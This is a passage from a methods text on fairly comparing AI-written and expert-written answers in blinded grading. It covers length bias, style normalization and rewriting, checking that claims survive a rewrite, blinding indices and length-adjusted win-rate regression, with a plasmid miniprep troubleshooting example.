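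Extra length seems to help short answers more than long ones. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* compared clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters, with AI replies, which averaged 1,471. Longer clinician replies got higher satisfaction ratings, but length made no clear difference among the AI replies. A two-line reply probably leaves out something the patient needs, while a half-page reply probably doesn't. However, the study was too small to show that the two patterns really differ.

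In the bulleted miniprep answer, the elution tip is relevant content and the opening and closing lines are padding. Other statements fall in between, like the PCR caveat that helps only someone who has just changed enzymes. Only a grader who knows the question well can tell useful content from padding, and adjusting scores by word count can't separate the two.

An evaluator can measure how graders treat added framing and added content by using three versions of one answer: the original, the original plus 70 words of framing, and the original plus 70 words of relevant biology. Each grader should see only one version. If the average scores were 6.0, 6.5 and 7.5, graders would be giving half a point for length alone and another point for content. Wu and Aji's experiment had no version with added framing, so we can't tell how much of the long answers' advantage was deserved.

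An answer can also deserve its score without showing how much its author knows. The expert may know the elution tip but have left it out because it seemed unlikely to be the problem. Experts who are given a time limit or asked to be brief will leave out a lot that they know. If the model isn't given the same limits, its higher score partly reflects the difference in instructions.

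## Preparing answers so that style does not reveal the source

Normalization means making answers from both sources alike in length, layout and style before anyone grades them. It works best when it starts before anyone writes an answer, because every later edit could change the biology. A sensible order is:

1. Give the experts and the model the same instructions, word range and template.
2. Strip self-identification, greetings and generic disclaimers.
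3. Put fonts, lists and references into one format.
4. Rewrite the answers only if cues remain.
5. Check that every factual claim has survived.
6. Try the answers on graders who will not take part in the main study.

The fullest example comes from computer science. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected research ideas about language models from 49 researchers and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had 79 researchers review the ideas without knowing which source each came from.

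### Giving both sources the same task

Si and colleagues gave the human researchers and the model the same topic descriptions, worked example and seven-part template, which ran from a title to a fallback plan. Each researcher picked a topic and the model then produced an idea on it, so the choice of topic couldn't reveal the source.

They also gave the experts a fair chance to do well. The researchers had ten days and received $300 per idea, with a $1,000 bonus for the top five, and they spent an average of 5.5 hours. The law professors described earlier had about three minutes per answer. Even these better conditions did not ensure the researchers' best work. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas.

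A template alone doesn't equalize length. The AI-written ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so a word range is also needed. Evaluators can base the range on trial answers from a few experts. If they base it on how much the model writes without a limit, the experts will have to pad their answers.

For the miniprep question, the template could ask for the most likely cause, other causes worth checking and a fix for each, in 90 to 120 words of plain text. The model's answer would then have to name a most likely cause, and the expert's would have room for the elution tip. This would make the comparison a better test of each source's knowledge, though both answers would differ slightly from what the sources would have written without the template.

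Instructions about length and format leave a model's wording largely intact. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of four models had written an answer. It was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary answers, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 93.0% when the prompt limited answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text instead. The classifier only had to tell the models from one another, not from people.

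### Labels, layout and references

The first and last lines of an answer are the easiest cues to remove. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained named the right model about half the time from an answer's first token alone. ChatGPT often began with "certainly", while Claude often began by referring back to the text it had been given. Closing offers of more help are just as revealing. An editor should work from a written list and apply it to both sources, removing an expert's "Hope this helps!" as well but keeping necessary safety steps.

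Layout deserves separate attention because it can identify a model even without the words. Sun and colleagues replaced the text of answers from five models with "xxx" and kept only the headings, bold type, lists and other formatting. A classifier still identified the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Converting every answer to plain paragraphs is usually safer than converting them all to lists. To turn an expert's paragraph into a list, an editor has to decide where each point ends and which points are equally important, which adds structure the author didn't provide. To turn bullets into paragraphs, the editor only has to keep them in order. References can all use the same short format, as long as each claim keeps any source given for it.

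In *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, Keles, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked both models 33 questions in Turkish about blood clots in the deep veins of the leg. Before three surgeons rated the answers, the researchers standardized the formatting, including font type and size, but left the wording unchanged. The study included no expert-written answers, so it can't show whether uniform formatting helps to hide AI answers among human ones.

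When graders see answers in pairs, the lengths have to match within each pair, not just on average. In the study by Keles and colleagues, the two models' answers averaged 140 and 146 words, a difference that could easily be chance. But by the study's printed word counts, the two answers to the same question differed by 38 words on average, and in one case by 120.

Another partial measure is to avoid telling graders that an AI wrote any of the answers. Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026) did this in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*. They put 71 questions to five cardiologists and to a version of GPT-4 that could consult a treatment guideline. The questions were about cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart. Graders saw each pair of answers in random order, labeled "Answer A" and "Answer B", and didn't know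 that one of them came from an AI.

Graders could have identified the AI-written answers by their layout. Lists appeared in 60 of the 71 AI-written answers and in only 3 of the cardiologists'. A grader who attributed the answer with a list to the AI, and guessed when both or neither had one, would have been right about 90% of the time. Not telling graders that AI had written some of the answers probably meant that fewer of them looked for signs of it, but they could still notice the pattern, and Fujiki and colleagues accept that some may have inferred the source.

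Not telling graders that AI is involved also does not reduce a preference for longer and tidier answers. In the study by Fujiki and colleagues, the AI won 83.6% of the judgments by cardiologists and 81.1% of those by physicians from other fields, and the researchers concede that presentation may have contributed. Among the physicians from other fields, the share of judgments favoring the AI ranged from 31.0% to 97.2% per physician, so a different panel of ten could have produced a noticeably different win rate.

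### Rewriting both sources

If the cue audit described earlier still separates the sources after these edits, the remaining option is to have a person or a model reword each answer while trying to keep its content. Si and colleagues used a language model. Their instructions allowed it to change wording, punctuation and layout, and to replace informal phrases with vocabulary like the template's, but nothing else.

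Afterward, expert judges who tried to tell the AI-written ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But Si and colleagues describe the check as small-scale. If it had consisted of 20 judgments, for example, 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The ideas also still differed in content. Reviewers complained that AI-written ideas were vague about implementation, while human ideas tended to stay closer to existing research.

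Answers from both sources have to go through the same rewriter because a rewriter leaves its own marks. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewriting by GPT-3.5 made authors' styles less distinctive and shifted them in particular directions. For example, software that estimates an author's age from a text gave estimates about 1.1 standard deviations higher after the rewrite. If an evaluator rewrote only the AI-written answers, a grader could learn to recognize the rewriter's style instead of the model's.

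In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) rewrote only the AI-written texts in a collection about financial risk. Before the rewriting, a classifier could identify with 98.7% accuracy which of seven models wrote a text. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after another model rewrote the texts in the style of company filings. Yet software could still separate AI-written from human texts almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. This may be partly because the AI-written texts were summaries and the human ones were extracts from filings, so they differed in more than style.

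A little algebra shows what happens to the scores. Let a and e be the scores that the AI-written and expert-written answers would get for content, and let r be what the rewriter's habits add. If only the AI-written answer goes through the rewriter, the measured difference is

(a + r) − e.

If both do, it is

(a + r) − (e + r) = a − e.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *RATE*, a method for finding which features of a text raise its score from a reward model. To test the method, they chose a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and scrambled the spelling in many of the reviews that did. They then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would make starting with a vowel seem to lower the score. So they had GPT-4o rewrite the review again to restore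 the vowel. That version also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.

The cancellation works only if the rewriter affects both versions equally, as Reber and colleagues assume, but it may not do so when experts are compared with models. Experts make more typing errors and write less formally, so a rewriter has more to change in their answers. If it adds r₁ to the model's score and r₂ to the expert's, the measured difference is a − e + r₁ − r₂. A rewriter may also leave its own prose almost unchanged, so it is sensible to choose one from a developer whose models aren't in the comparison.

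Evaluators can easily overestimate how well rewriting hides an answer's source. Armstrong's classifier was 53.1% accurate on rewritten texts when it had seen none in training. A similar classifier trained on examples of the same kinds of rewriting named the model at least 99.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues also trained on rewritten answers, and their classifier's accuracy stayed above 91% after paraphrasing or translation into Chinese. An evaluator who repeats the cue audit after rewriting therefore has to retrain the classifier on the rewritten answers. A grader who reads a hundred rewritten answers may also learn some of the patterns.

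In tests by Sun and colleagues, summarizing each answer in a paragraph hid its source best, reducing the accuracy of source identification to 58.1%. But summaries leave things out, so this method is also likely to remove the most biological content.

### How a rewriter changes the biology

A model that rewrites answers may correct errors in them without being asked. GPT-4o did this with spelling, and a model that knows biology may do it with a wrong volume, such as the "50 ml" for 50 µl mentioned earlier. Graders would then never see the mistake. Such corrections would probably favor the experts at present, because they make more errors than the best models on the UK AI Security Institute's troubleshooting questions.

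A lost quantity can be harder to notice because the sentence still reads well. For example, "Drop to 3 ml" becomes "use a smaller volume", which is true but less useful at the bench. Losing quantities puts whichever source gives more figures at a disadvantage.

A rewriter can also remove justified uncertainty. "You probably overloaded it" becomes "The prep was overloaded", which claims more than the expert knows. This may help the expert, since people trust confident answers more, but the grader would no longer be judging what the expert wrote.

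In the study by Si and colleagues, the first author compared every human idea with its rewritten version to make sure nothing was missing. The paper describes no such check for the AI-written ideas. It also discloses that the first author had expected the AI to do better. Nothing suggests that this affected the check, but a biologist with no stake in the result would be a safer choice, and should check both the human and the AI answers.

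Checking that a rewrite preserves an answer's meaning is simple but slow. Before the rewrite, one person breaks each answer into single claims and records any number, condition, ranking or degree of certainty. A second person then marks each claim as kept, changed or lost in the rewritten version and notes anything new. An editor restores the original meaning by hand, including the original mistakes. The editor should restore a claim even if it reveals the answer's source.

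### The miniprep answers before and after

The two miniprep answers had no common word range or template, so the later steps must remove more differences in style. The editor removes the AI-written answer's bullets, bold labels, first sentence and closing summary, along with the advice to consult the manufacturer's guide. The editor cuts "It is important to note that" but keeps the remark it introduces, that yields vary between kits and strains, because this could matter to someone who has just changed strains.

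Suppose a rewriter then turns both answers into plain, impersonal prose. Its output here is invented to show typical problems. The expert's answer contains 11 claims:

| Expert's claim | After rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading is probably the cause | Overloading is the cause | Changed |
| Above about 5 ml of dense overnight culture, lysis is incomplete | Same | Kept |
| Plasmid is then lost with the debris | Same | Kept |
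| Use 3 ml | Use a smaller volume | Changed |
| Use fresh culture, under 16 hours old | Same | Kept |
| Keep the antibiotic in the culture | Same | Kept |
| Check the wash buffer for ethanol | Same | Kept |
| People forget to add the ethanol | Missing | Lost |
| With a low-copy plasmid, this yield may be normal | Same | Kept |
| Pooling a few preps is an option | Same | Kept |
| Changing the kit isn't worthwhile | Same | Kept |

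The AI-written answer contains 16:

| Model's claim | After editing and rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| These causes are the most common | Same | Kept |
| Cultures grown too long contain dead cells and degraded DNA | Same | Kept |
| Use a fresh overnight culture, ideally 12–16 hours old | Same | Kept |
| Without the right antibiotic, bacteria may lose the plasmid | Without it, they lose the plasmid | Changed |
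| Confirm that the antibiotic is correct and still active | Same | Kept |
| Too many cells can overwhelm the lysis buffer and trap plasmid in the debris | Same | Kept |
| Use less culture | Same | Kept |
| Mix gently but thoroughly | Same | Kept |
| Low-copy plasmids give less DNA | Same | Kept |
| A low-copy plasmid may need more culture | Same | Kept |
| Without ethanol in the wash buffer, DNA may wash off the column | Same | Kept |
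| Apply elution buffer to the center of the membrane | Same | Kept |
| Wait at least one minute before spinning | Wait one minute | Changed |
| Check one step at a time | Same | Kept |
| Yields vary between kits and strains | Same | Kept |
| If the problem persists, consult the manufacturer's guide | Missing | Lost |

The expert's answer keeps 8 claims, with 2 changed and 1 lost. The model's keeps 13, with 2 changed and 1 lost, which the editor cut on purpose. None of this damage shows in the scores on the ten-point rubric used earlier. The expert's answer still gets nine points and the model's still gets ten, because the rubric has no item for "probably", "3 ml" or "at least".

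After the editor restores everything except the advice about the guide, the expert's answer reads:

> You probably used too much culture. Above about 5 ml of dense overnight culture, the lysis buffer can't fully lyse the cells, and you lose plasmid with the debris. I would use 3 ml of fresh culture (under 16 hours) with the antibiotic still in it, then check that the wash buffer contains ethanol, because people forget to add it. If the plasmid is low-copy, this yield may be normal, and you could pool a few preps. I wouldn't change the kit.

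And the model's:

> These are the most common causes. Cultures grown for too long contain dead cells and degraded DNA, so it's better to use a fresh overnight culture, ideally 12–16 hours old. Bacteria may lose the plasmid without the right antibiotic, so it's worth confirming that yours is correct and still active. Too many cells can overwhelm the lysis buffer and trap plasmid in the debris, so it helps to use less culture and mix gently but thoroughly. Low-copy plasmids give less DNA, so you may need more culture. DNA may wash off the column if the wash buffer lacks ethanol. The elution buffer should go on the center of the membrane and sit for at least one minute before spinning. It's best to check one step at a time. Yields vary between kits and strains.

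The expert's answer is now about 80 words and the AI-written one about 120, making it about one and a half times as long, down from nearly three times. Most of the remaining difference is in content, so an editor can't remove it without cutting claims from the AI-written answer or inventing them for the expert's. A shared template would have narrowed the gap further by requiring more causes from the expert and a ranking from the model.

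A careful grader might still tell these answers apart, because one commits to a cause and mentions what people forget, while the other gives the standard list. But the grader would now be relying mostly on how each author thinks about a failed miniprep, which is part of what the comparison is supposed to measure.

### The pilot and the cost of each step

A few pilot graders should read some of the prepared pairs, guess the source of each answer and explain each guess. They can't join the main study, because they now know what to look for. The editor can remove any stock phrase or layout habit they mention from all the answers, and can stop editing when they mention only the biology.

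The table gives rough planning estimates for 100 questions, or 200 answers of about 100 words each.

| Step | Approximate cost | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions and template | A day or two of design, plus more writing time for experts | Voice, vocabulary, choice of points |
| Stripping | 7 hours of editing | Layout and wording |
| Unifying the format | 10 hours of editing | Wording, hedging, number of points |
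| Rewriting | Under a dollar in model fees, plus time to test the instructions | The rewriter's habits, choice and order of points |
| Content check | 50 hours of biologists' time | Any cue that carries content |
| Pilot | 8 hours, for four graders with 20 pairs each | Whatever the pilot graders missed |

Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite. Checking costs more than rewriting, because someone has to check the full content of every rewritten answer. Without rewriting, they only need to check the passages an editor changed. For a small comparison, the money may be better spent on the first three steps and more graders.

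### Clarity that users would miss

Normalization can remove features that help real users. Labels such as "Wash buffer:" can help a student with a failed miniprep find advice quickly. If the model reliably writes that way and experts don't, graders who see only plain paragraphs are judging an answer that no user will get. In the deep vein thrombosis study, the surgeons rated ChatGPT's answers easier to understand than Claude's, but the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. Patients might reasonably care how easy an answer is to understand, and heavy rewriting could erase that difference.

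Normalizing style is right when an evaluator wants to test whether a model knows as much biology as an expert, because layout is a distraction. But if the evaluator wants to measure how much a model helps people, normalizing style could lead them to underestimate the model, because clear writing is part of the help.

But a grader's preference for the original layout is weak evidence that the layout helps. As Steyvers and colleagues found with long explanations, presentation can raise people's confidence without helping them spot wrong answers. Even careful grading of normalized text can fail to predict what happens when someone acts on it. Reviewers in the 2024 study of research ideas rated the AI-written ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours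 carrying out randomly assigned AI or human ideas. When other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing the source, the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Normalizing the style of answers may remove layout that helps readers, which is a good reason to keep the originals and interpret the normalized win rate carefully. The normalized versions still need to be graded, because a higher score for the originals could come from real clarity or from graders' taste for bullet points. Finding out whether a layout helps would take an experiment in which people use the answers, such as timing students as they diagnose a failed miniprep.

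### Grading both versions

Evaluators who need to know how much presentation affects grades can have the original and normalized answers graded in separate arms. They assign each grader at random to one arm and use the same pairs of answers in both. No grader should see both versions of an answer, since the original would reveal the stylistic cues that normalization removed.

If the model wins 65% of comparisons with the original answers and 64% with the normalized ones, style probably made little difference overall, although aversion to AI and a preference for length could have offset each other in the original arm. If it wins 65% and 50%, most of its lead depended on presentation. If it wins 50% and 60%, graders may have been marking down answers they recognized as AI-written. All three readings assume that the content check found no uncorrected damage, since the normalized arm might otherwise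 differ because the rewriter dropped the expert's figures.

A second arm is worth adding when the answers needed heavy rewriting or the evaluator wants to make claims about both knowledge and usefulness. Si and colleagues had only the restyled ideas reviewed, so nobody knows whether the restyling widened or narrowed the gap in novelty. If the first three steps were enough, the two versions will be so similar that a second arm would mostly measure noise. Detecting a 10-point difference in win rate with 80% probability takes about 390 independent comparisons per arm, and a 20-point difference takes about 100.

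The two arms also differ in more than layout, because only the normalized answers contain the rewriter's stylistic habits. To isolate the effect of bullets, an evaluator can use the double rewrite from Reber and colleagues. The rewriter turns the bulleted miniprep answer into a paragraph, then turns that paragraph back into bullets. One group of graders scores the paragraph and another scores the new bulleted version. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the effects of its habits should largely cancel when the evaluator compares the scores.

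With this method, Reber and colleagues found that length affected the scores from the reward models they tested much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Much of the apparent effect came from other features that long answers tended to share. The same could be true of biologists' grades, but the method has to be tried on human graders to find out.

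## Testing whether blinding held and adjusting for length

Even after careful preparation, graders may recognize the AI-written answers, and the answers in some pairs will usually still differ in length. Evaluators can check for recognition by asking graders who they think wrote each answer, and can use a regression to estimate how the model would have done at equal length. Both methods take little effort, but either can produce a number that looks precise and is wrong.

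### Asking graders who wrote the answer

The question asking graders who wrote an answer needs three options: AI, expert and "don't know". Graders who pick AI or expert should also say how sure they are and why they chose it. *Study Protocol- Lumbar Epidural Steroid Injections for Spinal Stenosis (LESS)* collects trial patients' guesses about their treatment in the same way.

Evaluators should wait until graders have finished scoring before asking them which answers they think came from an AI. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists judged whether diagnostic material came from an AI before making their own diagnosis. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest, so they could hardly tell. Asking first was still risky, because a grader who has just decided that an answer came from an AI may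 let that belief affect the score.

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), ten cardiologists reviewed heart measurements made by an AI or by a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound imaging, and guessed after each case which of the two had made them. This timing protects only the first case, because after that the cardiologists know the question is coming. To protect every score, evaluators have to wait until a grader has finished scoring, then show some of the answers again and ask the grader to guess their source. But the grader has read many answers by then and may have learned the model's style, so these late guesses probably overstate how much the grader recognized at the start.

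Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when participants are asked to guess their treatment. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, they surveyed women in two trials of a fertility procedure that takes a small sample of the womb lining. Some women had the real procedure and others a sham. The researchers randomly assigned them to guess which one they had received either early or about three months later. Of 113 women who guessed at both times, 85 (75%) gave the same answer. Timing made little difference, but they also mention a concern that repeated questions encourage people to try to find out which treatment they had. Evaluators could use the same design by asking half the graders to guess whether AI wrote each answer right after they grade it, and the other half only at the end. If the two halves score the answers differently, the question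 has probably affected the grading.

Researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option when testing blinding. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, report that 29% of patients chose it at one site of a heart trial and 72% at another. They attribute the difference to how staff and patients interacted, and propose removing the option and having people guess. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, object that requiring a guess hides real uncertainty and that some people may not answer at all.

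Asking graders who answer "don't know" to guess anyway avoids most of this problem. In a statin trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyze, researchers asked this of participants who had answered "don't know". About 48% of those on the drug and 44% of those on the placebo guessed that they were on the drug. These rates are close, so most of these people really didn't know. If graders who say "don't know" then pick the AI-written answer 70% of the time, they had a suspicion they didn't want to commit to.

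### Bang's index and James's index

A blinding index condenses the guesses into one number. Bang's index, from 2004, treats each source separately. For the AI-written answers, it is

B = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know".

If graders judge 200 AI-written answers and make 120 correct guesses, 40 incorrect guesses and 40 "don't know" responses, the index is (120 − 40) / 200 = 0.40. It ranges from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right, and is 0 when there are as many right guesses as wrong ones. If the "don't know" responses would have split evenly between right and wrong guesses, an index of B corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + B) / 2, or 70% in this example.

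For n independent guesses, of which a share c is correct and a share i incorrect, the standard error is

√((c + i − B²) / n).

In the example, the standard error is about 0.057, which gives a 95% range of 0.29 to 0.51. With 30 guesses and no "don't know" responses, an index of 0 would have a 95% range of −0.36 to 0.36, so a small check can't show that blinding held.

Researchers often describe an index between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, though some use a cutoff of 0.3, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call such cutoffs ad hoc. In the trial by He and colleagues, the cardiologists' indices were well within either cutoff, at 0.075 for the AI's measurements and 0.088 for the sonographers'. These values follow from the published counts, but He and colleagues print them the other way round.

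For pairwise comparisons, evaluators can estimate how much bias shifted the win rate instead of relying on a cutoff. If graders correctly identify the AI-written answer with probability p, Bang's index B is 2p − 1, the same term used in the earlier formula for that shift. The shift is therefore δB, where δ is how many percentage points the model loses when graders know the source. With an index of 0.20, a δ of 7 lowers the model's win rate by 1.4 points, and a δ of 17 lowers it by 3.4. Whether a shift of that size matters depends on how close the result is.

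James's index, from 1996, pools both sources and treats "don't know" as the best possible response. It gives a correct guess a weight of 0, an incorrect one 0.5 and a "don't know" 1, then compares the weighted total with what chance would produce. When both sources have equally many answers and the same pattern of guesses, the formula simplifies to

J = (1 + D − B) / 2,

where D is the share of "don't know" responses. A value of 0 means that every guess was right, 0.5 is what random guessing gives, and researchers usually read anything above 0.5 as successful blinding. The table applies both indices to 200 guesses per source.

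| Correct | Incorrect | Don't know | Bang's index | James's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 140 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 120 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

In the fourth row, every grader who committed to a guess was right, yet James's index still indicates successful blinding. In the last row, the graders were always wrong, which means they could tell the sources apart perfectly but had swapped the labels. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* (Arandjelović, 2012) makes this point about clinical trials. Evaluators should therefore treat a strongly negative value as a failure of blinding.

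Neither value of Bang's index means much without the other. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyze, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture guessed the same, giving an index of −0.81. Because nearly everyone gave the same answer, the guesses revealed little about who had received which treatment. A suspicious grader who labels every answer "AI" would likewise get 1 for the model's answers and −1 for the experts'.

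The average of the two indices handles such cases. It equals the share of AI-written answers that graders call AI minus the share of expert-written answers they call AI, with any "don't know" responses split evenly. Petroff and colleagues propose this difference as a standalone index.

The reviewers in the radiation oncology study by Dennstädt and colleagues identified 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the experts'. Bang's index is therefore 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 for the model and 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 for the experts, with an average of 0.50. James's full formula gives about 0.28. Blinding failed by all these measures, though with only 50 AI-written answers, the model's Bang index could be from about 0.19 to 0.69.

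The index should not weight guesses by how confident graders are. Versions of both indices do this, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weights, and Arandjelović points out that more detailed responses can then make the assessment worse. Calculating the index separately for confident and hesitant guesses is simpler. Evaluators should also publish the raw counts, since the choice of method can greatly change the result. In one invented dataset, 15 of 100 people in each group guess correctly and the rest answer "don't know". Petroff and colleagues split the "don't know" responses evenly and get 0.15, while Muñoz Laguna and colleagues leave them out and get 1 with the same index.

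### When guesses follow quality

Graders can also guess the source from how good an answer seems. Women in the fertility trials seem to have similarly taken pregnancy as a sign that they had received the real procedure, although the trials found no evidence that it helped anyone conceive. All nine women who conceived after the real procedure and guessed late thought they had received it, and so did five of the eight who conceived after the sham.

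Graders who think experts know more will attribute the better answers to experts. Suppose a grader scores 100 answers from each source, giving each an 8 or a 4, and only then attributes every 8 to an expert and every 4 to the AI. This grader notices no stylistic cues and scores without bias.

Blinding can appear to fail if a grader scores every answer 4 or 8 and guesses that the 4s are AI-written and the 8s are by experts. If the experts and the model each supply 100 equally good answers, and half of each set scores 8, the blinding index is 0 for both sources. But the answers guessed to be AI-written average 4 and the others average 8, so an evaluator who compared scores by guess would see a large bias against AI that doesn't exist. If 60 of the experts' answers and 40 of the model's score 8, the index rises to 0.20 for each source, even though the grader used no stylistic cues. If 40 of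 the experts' answers and 60 of the model's score 8, it falls to −0.20.

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* warns that correct guesses made during or after a trial aren't clear evidence of bias, because a treatment that works can reveal who received it. CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials, no longer recommends reporting tests of blinding. Lensen and colleagues' explanation for the change is that unblinding matters because of how it affects behavior, which a guess doesn't measure.

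Arandjelović proposes comparing the two groups only among people who made the same guess. The heart trial by He et al. reports such a breakdown. Cardiologists changed the AI's measurements less than the sonographers' whether they guessed AI, guessed sonographer or were unsure. This suggests that beliefs about the source didn't create the AI's advantage.

However, matching answers by the grader's guess about who wrote them can hide a real difference if the grader based that guess on the score. In the invented example where experts do better, their answers average 6.4 and the model's average 5.6. Every answer the grader attributed to an expert scored 8, and every answer attributed to the AI scored 4, whoever wrote it. Comparing experts with the model within either group therefore shows no difference, even though the experts were better.

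The reverse comparison, of guesses among answers with the same score, is safer. In the example, the grader attributes every answer scored 8 to an expert, so guesses don't depend on the source once the score is fixed. If graders called 55% of the model's 8s AI-written but only 20% of the experts' 8s, they must have used something other than the quality that the score recorded. Graders' stated reasons can help identify it.

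Evaluators could also ask people who know no biology to guess which answers are AI-written. These readers mostly can't tell which advice is right, so they have to rely on style, length and apparent completeness. If their blinding index is 0.35 and the graders' is 0.40, surface features could account for nearly all of the graders' recognition. If the non-biologists' index is 0 instead, the graders were probably responding to the biology, or to how biologists talk about it.

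### Guesses by the same grader and on the same question

The standard error given above treats every guess as independent, but guesses by the same grader rarely are. If each grader makes m guesses, and ρ is the correlation between the same grader's guesses being right, the effective number of guesses is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ten graders make 20 guesses each and ρ is 0.1, the 200 guesses in the first example carry about as much information as 69 independent guesses. The 95% range for the index of 0.40 then widens from 0.29–0.51 to 0.21–0.59.

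Guesses by the same grader or about the same question are not independent. If the model's answer on minipreps contains an obvious chatbot phrase and five graders read it, their five correct guesses all come from that one phrase. Evaluators can account for this by randomly resampling whole graders and whole questions thousands of times and recalculating the blinding index each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. They should also calculate an index for each grader, since opposite guesses can cancel out in the average.

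### A regression for length

Graders' guesses about who wrote each answer can't show whether they prefer longer answers, so evaluators have to adjust for length separately. The best-known method is described in *Does style matter?*, from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. The method starts with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and converts the difference between two strengths into a probability of winning. The method then adds terms for length, headings, bold type and lists.

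With one AI model, a group of experts and length as the only style feature, the probability that the AI-written answer wins is

1 / (1 + e^−(β + γz)), where z = (AI length − expert length) / (AI length + expert length).

Here β is the model's advantage at equal length, and γ, the length coefficient, measures how much graders favor longer answers. Dividing by the total length makes z a relative difference. A 20-word gap gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 words long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

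The Hannover study had median lengths of 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the physicians. If an evaluator had those lengths in every pair, z would be 109 / 263 = 0.414. Now let the AI-written answers win 72% of comparisons and assume a γ of 1.2. The adjustment takes three steps:

1. Convert the raw win rate to log-odds: ln(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.944.
2. Subtract the credit for length: 0.944 − 1.2 × 0.414 = 0.447.
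3. Convert back: 1 / (1 + e^−0.447) = 0.61.

At equal length, the model would win about 61% of the time.

The 1.2 is an assumption. LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 can't replace it, because LMSYS rescales z before fitting the model and the coefficient is therefore in different units. It is still useful for comparing features. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were all between 0.019 and 0.031, about a tenth as large. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer and the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length.

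### Why the coefficient may be impossible to estimate

When the AI-written answer is longer by the same proportion in every pair, the data can't provide γ. The regression has to satisfy

β + 0.414γ = 0.944,

which is one equation with two unknowns. Every row of this table fits the observed 72% equally well.

| Length coefficient γ | AI win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
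| 1.2 | 61% |
| 1.8 | 55% |
| 2.4 | 49% |

An analyst could report either that the model clearly beats the experts or that it doesn't, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which conclusion is correct. Some statistical software will still produce a result, but it will depend on the software's default assumptions. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues suggest choosing a blinding index before a trial begins, and evaluators have even more reason to choose the length model in advance.

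Real answers vary somewhat, but a little variation still leaves the estimate of γ imprecise. With 500 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.05 in z, the 95% margin of error on γ is about ±3.9, wider than the full range of values in the table. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it shrinks to about ±0.65.

Pairs from a single source solve much of the problem. If a grader compares two AI-written answers, or two expert-written ones, β drops out and only γz remains. When one answer is twice as long as the other, z is 1/3. If graders prefer the longer one 60% of the time, then

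γ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) / (1/3) ≈ 1.2.

An evaluator needs many of these pairs, because even 300 would leave γ uncertain by about ±0.7. The adjusted win rate could then be anywhere from roughly 54% to 67%, before counting the uncertainty in the raw 72%. The pairs also make the source harder to guess, because graders can no longer assume that each pair contains exactly one AI-written answer.

The longer of two answers from one model may also be the better one, so it is best to have the same expert or model write a short and a long version that make identical claims. Evaluators should estimate γ separately for AI pairs and expert pairs, since extra words may help a terse answer more than a full one. If γ is 0.6 for the AI pairs and 1.8 for the expert pairs, the adjusted win rate is 67% using the first estimate and 55% using the second, and the evaluator should report both.

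### How adjustment removes earned credit

If graders counted only correct, relevant points and ignored length, the model's answers would win because they contain more points, which also makes them longer. Among pairs from one source, the longer answer would usually have more points too, so it would usually win and γ would be positive. The adjustment would then lower the model's win rate from 72% to 61%, even though the graders gave no credit for length.

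The LMSYS analysis is observational, and LMSYS warns that length and quality may rise together, as when a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

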